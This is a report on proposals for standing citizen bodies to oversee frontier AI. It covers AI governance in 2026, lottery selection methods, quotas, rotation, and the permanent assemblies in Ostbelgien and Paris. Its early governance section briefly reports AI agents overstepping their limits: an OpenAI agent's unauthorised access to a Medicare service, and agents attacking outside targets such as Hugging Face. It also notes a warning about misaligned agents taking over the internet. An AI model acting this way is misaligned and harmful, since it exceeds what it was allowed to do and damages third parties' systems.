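# Proposals for standing citizen bodies to oversee AI development

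## What standing citizen bodies are and why they are proposed for AI

A standing citizen body is a permanent institution in which members of the public take part in oversight. Proposals for artificial intelligence would have such a body advise on the development of advanced systems, set limits for it, or make some of the decisions itself. Its members would usually be ordinary people chosen by lottery for a fixed term. No government or company is known to have given such a body power over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposals draw on precedents from other fields, some decades old, and on a growing number of pilots in which members of the public discuss AI and submit their conclusions.

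Sortition means filling public roles by lottery instead of by election or appointment. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery to reflect a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and then makes recommendations or decisions. Organisers normally use a stratified lottery, which sets quotas so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes these assemblies, cites an OECD count of almost 600 by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. A lay member, by contrast, sits on an expert or regulatory board without belonging to the profession or industry that the board oversees.

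A government can convene a citizens' assembly once and dissolve it, or it can keep one going. Suppose a ministry invites a hundred people, drawn by lottery, to spend four weekends considering whom a company must tell, and how soon, when an AI model breaks into someone else's computer system during a test. The panel recommends a public notice within three days and then dissolves. Six months later, the ministry has settled on a private notice within thirty days, and companies have moved on to a kind of test the panel never heard about. The former members can do little more than write letters. A permanent body could ask the minister why three days became thirty, and could take up the new tests without waiting for an invitation. It would also have staff and some members who already know what a test environment is. Rotation, the replacement of members at fixed intervals and often a part of the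 body at a time, brings in new people while retaining that knowledge. But unless its charter lets it choose its own subjects and demand answers, a permanent body would have little advantage over a temporary one beyond experience.

### Who decides about frontier AI in late 2026

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to train and release, under safety policies that they write. These policies include risk thresholds, the stated levels of risk or capability above which a model may not go ahead without further safeguards. Governments run AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, but in the United States companies choose whether to take part in the testing. According to a blog post by Goryachev (2026), *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, the White House went over a testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, under which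 a company may submit a model to the government up to 30 days before release.

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine those that break them. Australia plans its own law. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that in November 2026 the Australian government announced a new AI regulator and duties for frontier developers to assess risks, admit third-party evaluators and report incidents. An OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June prompted the announcement.

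American federal AI policy has changed direction more than once. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a January 2025 order, in which President Trump told officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced models, and a July 2025 plan that treated AI as a race with China. In September 2026, pressure for a different course came from inside the industry.

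On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that this was needed because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, including the code repository Hugging Face. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-level access inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same pledge. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google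 DeepMind also backed the call. Trump dismissed the warnings behind it as hoaxes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

What came out of Washington was a voluntary pact. Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

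- internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others.

The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read it as making self-regulation the official response to a series of safety failures. Everyone in the four layers is an employee, a director or an auditor of the company concerned.

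The same is likely to hold for the industry's own project, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had first wanted federal supervision, modelled on the body that polices American brokers, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had yet defined its enforcement powers. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, SAFA would support third-party tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run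 tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The people under discussion for its top posts were former officials, a venture capitalist and AI researchers, some of whom nobody had yet approached. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accused the large American laboratories of forming a cartel, accepted the need for guardrails but said that "the dispute is over who writes them."

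The pledge on evaluators has moved fastest. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with employee-like access and would publish its results. The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), followed three weeks later. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. Its reason, that the details could help other developers go faster, is a serious one, but outside readers still have to take the central judgment on trust.

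Dave Karpf doubts that voluntary access can work at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and back the requirement with fines. He expects that an evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic but earns a fraction of an Anthropic salary will eventually apply for a job there. Amodei has since moved some way towards Karpf's view of the law's role. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and pacing. Such legislation would answer part of Karpf's objection, but it would not settle who judges how much risk is acceptable. Amodei's September essay says that society must have a say and that slower progress would leave time for public deliberation, but none of its three steps specifies where that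 deliberation would happen.

### The case for a permanent body

Advocates of standing citizen bodies want to provide that place, and their simplest argument for making it permanent is that the decisions recur. Between June and November 2026, the US government introduced voluntary testing, six companies signed the Accord, three of them began designing a standards authority, and one let evaluators in and then proposed a law. A panel that met in the spring would have deliberated about arrangements that no longer existed by the autumn. The models also change, so a judgment about how much risk is tolerable in one generation cannot simply be applied to the next. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

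This is a good argument for a standing institution, but it supports an ordinary regulator just as well. The case for citizens needs a further premise, which DemocracyNext supplies. It argues that the open questions about AI are political as well as technical, because they concern which harms matter most and who should bear them. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid, but they have no special authority on what chance is worth accepting for faster medical research. If such questions return with every generation of models, there is reason to have a group of citizens ready to consider them, though it is unclear whether they could keep up. DemocracyNext regards deliberation as a way to slow decisions "just enough", which will appeal more to people who already think AI is moving too fast.

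Another worry is that officials may ignore a panel's report once the panel has dissolved. Kris Rose, who worked on governance at Meta before joining IBM, says that organisers and officials treated many of the first experiments with public input on AI, in 2023, as "nice to have", and that it was easy to keep them separate from the real decisions. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) sees more promise in newer efforts, such as a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish and the Common Ground Panels in Utah, and suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would move from giving input towards oversight. His view of the early pilots is an insider's impression, and he doesn't count how many recommendations were adopted or ignored. Still, it is plausible that a dissolved panel is easier to ignore, because it has no staff to pursue a reply and no next meeting at which a ministry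 would be embarrassed not to have given one. A permanent body also needs docking, a formal or informal link to an institution that can act on its conclusions, because without it officials can shelve the body's advice year after year.

The main moral argument for these bodies concerns who bears the risk of AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making choices for everyone in private meetings, and that "nobody elected Altman" to decide how much harm the world should accept in return for the benefits. Many Americans also seem unhappy with the pace of development. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The results varied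 partly because of wording. The question with the highest figure included the option to stop or slow development "until their safety can be evaluated", while the one with the lowest mentioned no such condition. None of the five questions asked about citizen bodies, so the polls don't show whether respondents would support them.

An obvious objection to Austin is that Americans did elect a president, and he rejected a slowdown. Austin answers that the Accord did not come from a legislative choice, an open process or a public vote, and that the administration can approve or punish cooperation among the companies as it likes. Those are complaints about how an elected government behaves, and a better-behaved Congress would resolve them without any lottery. Moreover, no one elects the members of a citizens' assembly. They claim to speak for others because they resemble the population and have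 heard the evidence, and people who think that only a vote confers authority will not accept that claim.

The argument is harder to rebut when AI's effects cross borders. When an American company's agent entered Australia's Medicare service, Australians had no vote for the president who had declined to regulate the company and no say in its safety policy. Australia can pass laws about what happens on its own territory, but it cannot by itself set the pace of AI development in California. Because of this gap, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world and independent of both laboratories and governments. They also argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government that a slowdown is real if the laboratories bring them in and define the thresholds they apply.

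These arguments do not all favour the same institution, so the main forms proposed for AI differ. The argument that decisions about AI keep recurring supports a body with staff and institutional memory, which a few lay seats on a regulator could provide cheaply. The objection that the public did not choose the people making those decisions supports a larger and more independent body.

| Form | Who sits | What it would do |
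|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by stratified lottery from one country or region | Hear evidence and recommend, or in some versions decide, rules for AI development |
| Lay seats | A few people from outside the AI industry, alongside experts | Share in the decisions of a regulator or AI safety institute |
| Company forum | Users or other members of the public whom a company or its partner recruits | Advise the company on how its models should behave |
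| Release panel | A small group chosen by lottery, much like a jury | Approve or refuse the release of a particular frontier model |
| Global assembly | People chosen by lottery from the world's population | Judge how fast frontier AI should advance, and within what limits |

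## Choosing, briefing and rotating the members

Three of those five forms depend on a lottery. Because not everyone invited will take part, organisers invite a large number of people at random, set quotas, and draw the members from those who volunteer.

### Invitations and volunteers

How organisers send invitations depends on the records they can use. The UK Government had the Sortition Foundation, which selects panel members by lottery, write to thousands of randomly chosen households for a 2026 panel on digital identity with up to 120 members. French organisers dial random telephone numbers. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to choose towns first and then residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) describes how to involve few towns while sending more letters to the larger ones.

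Most people invited to join a citizens' panel say no or never reply. In 2024 Belgium's foreign ministry sent 16,200 invitations to a panel on AI and got 1,070 volunteers for 60 seats. Fewer than 7% of the invitations produced a volunteer, which the ministry considered a high response. Even so, this makes it harder to claim that the panel spoke for Belgium, because volunteers differ from people who decline. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of university graduates, who accept more often than others. On AI, enthusiasts and people who are already alarmed would probably also volunteer more often.

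The UK People's Panel on AI, which met around the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, drew its members from a narrower pool. According to Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*, the Sortition Foundation contacted people on an opt-in list. Over 490 expressed an interest, and a lottery picked 12 of them. People who join such a list probably like this sort of exercise more than most people do.

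No register covers the whole world, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change drew places before people. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, describe the procedure:

1. An algorithm drew 100 points on the map, weighted by population, with a cap so that large countries would not take too many.
2. A community organisation near each point, the "host", recruited four to six people within 200 kilometres.
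3. A second lottery, in a pool of 675, selected one person for each point.

The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and members, but some members called their hosts friends. Pandemic lockdowns had ruled out door-knocking in many places, and one Latin American host thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Curato and colleagues acknowledge that an impersonal lottery may be impossible in tight-knit communities. Recruiting friends would matter more for an assembly on AI if the hosts were groups that campaign on technology, since their friends probably lean the same way. The organisers' next assembly, on food and climate in 2026, kept the hosts but asked each for a larger pool. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, hosts were to find five to ten candidates per point, for 105 seats.

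### Quotas and the draw

Quotas correct for some of the bias among volunteers. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, where 30 to 36 of the 100 members must have a college degree. The Belgian ministry balanced its AI panel by gender, age, profession, language, town or country, and the nationality of each person's mother. The UK panel also balanced members by past experience of AI, including both complete newcomers and people who could confidently explain it. This is worth copying because it guards against a panel made up of enthusiasts. A quota on attitudes would go further, like the one in 2021 that required each climate assembly host to find four people who considered climate change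 an emergency and two who did not.

With quotas, volunteers no longer have equal chances of selection. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of 20 that must have ten of each. A graduate has a 1 in 8 chance and a non-graduate 1 in 2, and no algorithm can close that gap without breaking the quota. But when there are six or eight overlapping quotas, a great many different panels usually satisfy them all, and a poorly designed selection method can make the chances far more unequal than necessary.

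The Sortition Foundation's older method, LEGACY, added people one at a time and avoided choices that looked likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues found that it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, assigns a probability to each complete panel that meets the quotas, then draws one panel at random using those probabilities. It sets the probabilities so that the least favoured volunteer has the highest possible chance of selection, then does the same for the second least favoured, and so on.

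Ten real lotteries were re-run using two selection algorithms, LEGACY and LEXIMIN. In the largest, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so equal chances would have been 6.4% each. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03% under LEGACY and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. In the median lottery, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

LEXIMIN chooses among only a few possible panels, though, and de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that this can link volunteers' chances, so that one person's selection nearly determines whether another is selected. Their algorithm makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely, as if organisers drew names at random and started again until a draw met the quotas. Redrawing would take far too long, so the algorithm counts the valid panels instead, and it handled 78 of 86 real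 lotteries. Individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN but more equal than under LEGACY. A second version lets organisers set the individual chances first, then makes the draw as random as possible within them.

The extra randomness helps groups that the quotas don't cover. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, their panels were more likely than LEXIMIN-type panels to still meet those quotas by chance. This is an advantage for an AI body, because organisers can't yet know which divisions in the population will matter for the next generation of models.

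### How many members

For a simple random draw of *n* people, the 95% margin of error around an opinion held by a share *p* of the population is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the population is evenly split and *n* is 100, the margin is 9.8 percentage points. The chance that the draw includes no one from a group that makes up 5% of the population is 0.95 to the power *n*. The table applies both formulas to the sizes of some actual panels and to a body of 24.

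| Members | Margin of error, evenly split opinion | Chance that a 5% group is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (UK People's Panel) | 28 points | 54% |
| 24 | 20 points | 29% |
| 60 (Belgian AI panel) | 13 points | 5% |
| 100 (2021 Global Assembly) | 10 points | 0.6% |

Size matters most if the body's votes are binding. Suppose 60% of the population wants a stricter limit on AI development. Before any discussion, a random group of 24 would lack a majority for it 21% of the time, and a group of 100 about 3% of the time.

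Stratification changes the last column more than the middle one. A group that makes up 5% of the population has a proportional share of 1.2 seats out of 24, so a quota of at least one seat ensures that it is never absent. The effect on the margin of error is small. If one half of the population favours a rule by 70% to 30% and the other half opposes it by 70% to 30%, filling exactly 50 of 100 seats from each half cuts the margin of error only from 9.8 points to 9.0. If the two halves have the same views, stratification does not reduce the margin of error.

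Quotas are also set for one trait at a time. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, note that six traits with three values each make over 700 combinations, so a panel can have enough young people and enough rural people but no young rural people. None of these formulas accounts for the bias from volunteering. If people who trust technology companies are more likely to accept an invitation, a panel of 1,000 will be as skewed towards them as a panel of 100.

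Organisers limit these bodies to around 100 members because each member costs money and larger groups find it harder to deliberate. A group of 24 can perhaps question a witness better than a group of 100 can, but it is a poor guide to what the public would decide.

### Dropouts and replacements

Some people who win a seat never take it up. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and people with the least education left at higher rates, so dropout tends to undo the quotas. The researchers suggest that illness, childcare or a change of shift is harder to work around for someone with little money.

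Organisers usually keep alternates on standby and have to choose them before knowing who will be missing. Some draw a whole second panel, while others add people from groups in which they expect dropouts. An algorithm by Assos and colleagues uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out. It then simulates 300 possible sets of absentees and picks the alternates who would on average best restore the quotas. When the estimated risks were correct, having half as many alternates as panel members worked as well as keeping every remaining volunteer on call.

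In tests on three US assemblies, the predictions matched the actual dropouts well in only one. In the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to drop out did best. Both versions generally beat the usual methods, so organisers with poor data would still gain from choosing alternates for their combinations of traits.

However, this algorithm chooses alternates without a lottery and may favour people who are unlikely to drop out. In *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025) instead choose the initial panel to withstand dropouts, and set a floor and a ceiling on each volunteer's chance of selection. They also plan for several people being absent for the same reason, such as bad weather. As the gap between floor and ceiling narrowed, the final panel's fit to its quotas worsened at a roughly steady rate. Preparing for very large errors in the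 predicted dropout risks tended to do more harm than preparing for errors that were too small.

Both methods are designed for members who drop out around the opening day, but a standing body loses members throughout. If 2% of the members left each month, a panel would lose about 6% of them over three months and about 30% over an 18-month term. A standing body has time to see who has left and draw a similar replacement, but the newcomer will have missed the briefing, so it would make sense to train and pay a few alternates alongside each intake.

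### Briefing

Members normally start with a learning phase, as *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes. An advisory group prepares the materials, and members then question experts, interested parties and people affected by the issue. The advisory group picks most of these witnesses, but members can ask for others, which gives them some protection against a slanted selection. The whole process takes five to thirty days, spread over weeks or months.

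The two national AI panels were among the shortest. The British members had a two-hour video call and then four days in London. The Belgians met for three weekends, and many arrived knowing nothing about AI. Experts explained the technology, its possible effects on defence, healthcare and jobs, and the EU's AI Act. The panel later asked for deepfakes to be given a higher risk level than the Act gives them. So three weekends seem to be enough for people to form a considered view on a use of AI they can easily picture. Judging whether a company has tested a model properly for dangerous capabilities would take longer. Frazier's proposal for a citizen council on AI, discussed later, allows three months of briefing.

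Briefing can also narrow a debate. About 32% of the 2021 Global Assembly's members did not regard climate change as a global crisis when they were selected, close to the worldwide figure. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the group discussions, and little criticism of economic growth. The doubters may have changed their minds as they learned more, or they may have kept quiet. The evaluators suspect that the way a nine-member expert committee framed the evidence contributed. Organisers who set quotas for attitudes should therefore check whether members voice those attitudes.

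### Length of term and rotation

Permanent assemblies typically rotate their members every six months or every year, according to Kalaycı and Micha. There is a case for longer terms on a subject as technical as frontier AI, because a member who needs three months of briefing has only three useful months left in a six-month term, compared with 15 in an 18-month term.

Long terms also make members easier to influence. De Azevedo and Gölz cite unpredictability as a defence against bribery, since nobody can bribe a member before knowing who it will be. That defence ends once the members are drawn, and an AI company, or a campaign group that wants to stop it, then has the rest of the term to build relationships with them.

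Staggered terms keep experience in the body without keeping any one member for long. For example, a body of 24 members serving 18-month terms could replace eight of them every six months. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, rotates the members of its permanent council in much the same way.

| From month | Groups in office | Group that has just left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | none |
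| 6 | B, C, D | A, after 6 months |
| 12 | C, D, E | B, after 12 months |
| 18 | D, E, F | C, after 18 months |
| 24 | E, F, G | D, after 18 months |

Groups A and B serve short terms to start the rotation. From month 12 on, every change leaves eight members with a year's experience and eight with six months'. Replacing all 24 at once every 18 months would also need an average of 16 recruits a year, but would periodically leave the body with nobody who remembered the last model. Staggering costs more because it requires a lottery and a briefing twice a year instead of once every 18 months.

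Rotation also lets small groups take turns. In an example from Kalaycı and Micha, half the population belongs to one group, a quarter to another, and an eighth to each of two more. On a panel of four, the first group gets two seats, the second gets one, and the two smallest can alternate in the last. In the 24-member body, a 5% group is entitled to only 0.4 of a seat in each intake of eight, so organisers should set quotas for the whole body and count the sixteen members who are staying towards them.

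Kalaycı and Micha also show that it is difficult to guarantee good representation both in each panel and among everyone who has served so far. Their guarantee for both weakens exponentially as panels accumulate, whereas the one for everyone who has served does not. A body with binding powers should probably give priority to its current membership, because a group that gets its seat next year has no vote on this year's model.

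### Whom to draw from

A body that advises a national regulator would naturally draw its members from that country's population. The University of Edinburgh has published a recommendation for a standing assembly on AI in the UK that would mirror the population. Organisers still have to choose between citizens and residents. The Belgian ministry selected 60 Belgians. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the report of a Swiss assembly held in November 2025, draws on a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Residents seem the better choice, because a foreign nurse in a hospital that uses AI is subject to the same rules as her colleagues.

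A company could more easily recruit members from its users, since it already has their contact details. But that would leave out people affected by its models who have never opened an account, such as a call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot. The UK People's Panel deliberately included people new to AI, some of whom had never used an AI tool.

Everyone has a stake in how fast frontier AI should advance, so members could be drawn from the whole world. Democracy International's *Global Assembly* reports that in 2021, 60 of the 100 members came from Asia and 17 from Africa, and 70 earned ten US dollars a day or less. Five of the 100 locations used to select members were in the United States. An AI assembly selected the same way would give Americans about five seats in a body that would largely be judging American companies. Supporters would consider that fair, but it would do little to help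 the assembly's standing in Washington.

Giving everyone an equal chance of selection does not guarantee seats for the people most at risk. The 2021 draw selected no one from Haiti or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change, and for 2026 the organisers slightly raised the odds for vulnerable countries. For AI, it is harder to say who should get better odds. Countries with weak cyber defences have a claim, and so do countries where many young people work in call centres. Someone would have to decide this before the first draw, when there are no members to consult.

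## Permanent citizens' assemblies in Belgium and Paris

Ostbelgien, officially the German-speaking Community of Belgium, set up a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. The region has about 77,000 inhabitants and its own parliament, which legislates on subjects such as health and education. The parliament wanted the Council to be made up of people who had already served on a citizens' panel, but the region had held only one panel, with twenty members. The first Council therefore included six members from that panel and twelve residents chosen by lottery. The other six members, one appointed by each party in parliament, were the first to leave.

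### The Ostbelgien model on paper

The founding decree divides the work between two groups (reproduced in English in Niessen and Reuchamps, 2019, *Designing a Permanent Deliberative Citizens' Assembly*). The Council chooses subjects and follows up on the results. A separate panel, newly drawn for each subject, hears the evidence and writes the recommendations.

| | Citizens' Council | Citizens' panel |
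|---|---|---|
| Members | 24 | 25 to 50 |
| Lottery pool | Former panel members | Residents aged 16 or over, including foreigners |
| Term | 18 months, with a third of the seats changing every six months | One subject |
| Quorum | A majority, or two-thirds when fixing a panel's question | Four-fifths |
| Decisions | Consensus, failing that two-thirds | Consensus, failing that four-fifths, with dissenting opinions attached |

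Elected politicians, judges and senior officials cannot sit on a panel. The Council can also exclude anyone with an "extraordinarily large personal interest" in the subject, but it must give reasons, and the person can appeal to the parliament's leadership.

Under the original decree, the Council could consider subjects proposed by two of its own members, a parliamentary group, the government or 100 residents. A subject had to fall within the region's powers unless the parliament's leadership agreed to an exception. The Council decides how long a panel meets, who moderates it and which experts it hears. The permanent secretary, a member of the parliament's staff, organises this work under the Council's direction.

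After a panel reports, its members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister then write an opinion on each one, stating whether and how the government should carry it out and giving reasons for every rejection. They discuss these opinions with the panel at a second public meeting, and within a year they hold a third on what the government has done. The parliament can still reject recommendations, and Clarenne writes in *The German-language citizens’ dialogue from a legal perspective* that the decree gives citizens new procedural rights towards the parliament but no power to decide.

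### The care panel, 2019 to 2022

The first full cycle concerned care for the elderly and the sick. Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024) trace it from the start in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*. The new Council met in September 2019 and decided to consider only ideas from the public. It received 23. It rejected ten because they lay outside the region's powers or were too closely tied to one place or one person's experience, and opened the other 13 for signatures. Only two, on care workers and inclusive education, reached 100 signatures. The Council assigned care to the first panel, widening the question to include people who receive it, and kept inclusive education for the second.

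The panel first met in March 2020, but the pandemic interrupted its work until September. Over four one-day meetings, it heard from carers and nurses, then from care home managers and teachers at the regional nursing school. Because members could hardly visit a care home, they relied on these witnesses and on one another. Some members had parents in permanent care, and others managed computer systems for a living. A few members wrote a first draft between the second and third meetings, and the full panel changed little of substance afterwards. An earlier presentation, *From citizens to parliamentarians, and back* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2022), noted that the panel dropped issues on which it had no expert. The list of witnesses and a few drafters therefore had a large influence on the 14 final recommendations.

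The parliament received the recommendations warmly, perhaps too warmly. A reporter for BRF, the region's public broadcaster, found that most politicians at the first hearing asked polite, harmless questions and hardly challenged any of the recommendations. The health minister was blunter about what was feasible. One real disagreement concerned nurse training, where some panel members wanted the German system of paid apprenticeships. At the closing debate, a Socialist member of parliament told BRF that handling this disagreement had been especially valuable.

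The final hearing took place on 30 March 2022, two and a half years after the Council first met. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, an article on a German advocacy site that summarises a report on implementation, seven of the 14 recommendations had an effect. The region now has scholarships for trainee nurses, who must repay them if they later work elsewhere, and every care home has a relatives' council. The government also set staffing standards and raised pay in the sector by about 12% on average. It might well have raised pay anyway, since it was short of nurses after a pandemic, but the relatives' councils are easier to attribute to the panel.

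### Results in Ostbelgien so far

According to the same article, the parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four panels, in full or in modified form. Twenty of them came from the panel on affordable housing, which had made 45, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. The care and education panels had made 14 and 31. Those three panels made 90 recommendations in total, so the parliament must have adopted less than 46% of the recommendations from all four. The article's count is also generous, since it includes recommendations that parliament only reflected in its decisions.

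Some early recommendations asked for things that already existed, or were too vague to turn into law. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, report that panels now explain the purpose behind each recommendation, so legislators can act on the intention even when the wording does not work. Returning to a subject can also help. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that one panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

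Most of the research comes from a team at the university UCLouvain, whose members attend the meetings and trace each recommendation through the committee's final report. This method reliably shows how the parliament answered, but not what it would have done without a panel. Two team members, Christoph Niessen and Min Reuchamps, were among the 14 experts who designed the model. They disclose this and are frank about the model's faults, but an outside evaluation would be useful.

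Figures on participation are incomplete. OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, reports an acceptance rate of 10% among those invited, somewhat higher than the rate for the Belgian foreign ministry's AI panel. Ostbelgien, Paris and Brussels are not known to have published dropout rates. Under Ostbelgien's decree, panel members who leave after deliberations begin are not replaced, so a panel of 25 could become quite small.

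Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* cites an April 2020 survey in which only half the population knew of the model, and describes local media coverage as sparse. The survey took place a month after the first panel first met, so awareness may well have grown since. Gebauer and colleagues suspect that journalists stay away because the panels are amicable and deal with everyday problems.

Anna Stuers, the permanent secretary, says that participants felt politicians took them seriously and that the reasons given for rejecting recommendations were detailed and easy to follow. She runs the process, so she is not a neutral source. Mechtilde Neuens, who took part in the dialogue before becoming a Socialist member of parliament, was more reserved, telling BRF that the government cannot carry out every recommendation, or always finish within a year, and should therefore keep citizens informed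 for longer.

The Council's role has grown in practice. The decree entitled it to written progress reports, but Velghe and colleagues found that it now arranges informal meetings with ministers and that its representatives sit in on committee meetings. The parliament has also taken back some control. Five years after the decree, all parties voted to amend it, dropping the 100-signature rule, which proposals from the public had rarely satisfied. They also replaced the target of one to three panels a year with five per parliamentary term, because following up several sets of recommendations at once had overloaded the staff and the Council. At least one subject must now come from the parliament's leadership. Pesch, a BRF journalist, reports that the Council may choose from three suggestions. Velghe and colleagues see some value in asking citizens about forthcoming legislation, but think the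 parliament's control of the agenda should be monitored.

The citizens' assembly model is still in use. An eighth panel of about 30 people began work on land use in September 2026, according to BRF's *Achte Bürgerversammlung startet*. In November the Council invited residents to propose and vote on subjects for autumn 2027.

### Paris: from recommendations to a city bill

The same 100 members of the Paris Citizens' Assembly question officials and experts, assess the city's policies and write proposals, rather than dividing this work between a council and panels. They choose their subjects or receive them from the city's executive. They can submit non-binding motions and draft decisions to the Council of Paris, the elected city council. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des recommandations* (2025) explains that the city drew the first members from the municipal electoral roll, and those aged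 16 to 18 from holders of a citizen card. Adults from outside the EU, who cannot vote in French municipal elections, therefore could not be selected, although they could have been in Ostbelgien.

The Paris assembly's first cohort worked from November 2021 to March 2023 and chose three subjects: reading, energy renovation of housing, and rules for sharing the street. The city council adopted a motion on each. According to Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025), the city promised to report publicly and regularly on progress, but it didn't hold the first follow-up meeting until April 2024, thirteen months after the cohort finished its work.

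The second Paris cohort served from July 2023 to June 2024. It chose garden streets as one subject, and the executive set a second, which seems to have been homelessness. In July 2024 the city council adopted the assembly's Citizen Bill on Homelessness. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext and one of the experts who designed the Ostbelgien model, calls this in *From Recommendations to Implementation* the first time that a major political body directly passed legislation written by a citizens' assembly. "Legislation" slightly overstates it, since a French city council adopts municipal decisions and not statutes, but the members had produced a text the council could vote on, which few assemblies do.

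DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes the drafting:

1. A working group of members brought 43 recommendations to politicians and civil servants.
2. Together they went through the measures one by one, asking what was possible and how soon.
3. They merged some and discarded others, in discussions that were occasionally tense, until 20 remained.
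4. The full assembly debated and amended the text, then approved it unanimously.
5. Two members presented it to the city council and its committees.

In most assemblies, officials receive a finished report and take months to reply. Here the members heard officials' objections while the text could still be changed, but officials could also influence it before anyone outside had seen it. The unanimous vote suggests that members were satisfied with the result, though by then rejecting the text might have meant losing the whole bill. Even after the bill's adoption, housing people takes money and staff.

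### The Brussels climate assembly

The Brussels regional government launched its permanent climate assembly in 2023. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a climate research centre, finds that few national climate assemblies have clearly changed policy, partly because governments cannot always fit an assembly's suggestions into their policymaking. The briefing cites the permanent assemblies in Brussels and Milan as alternatives.

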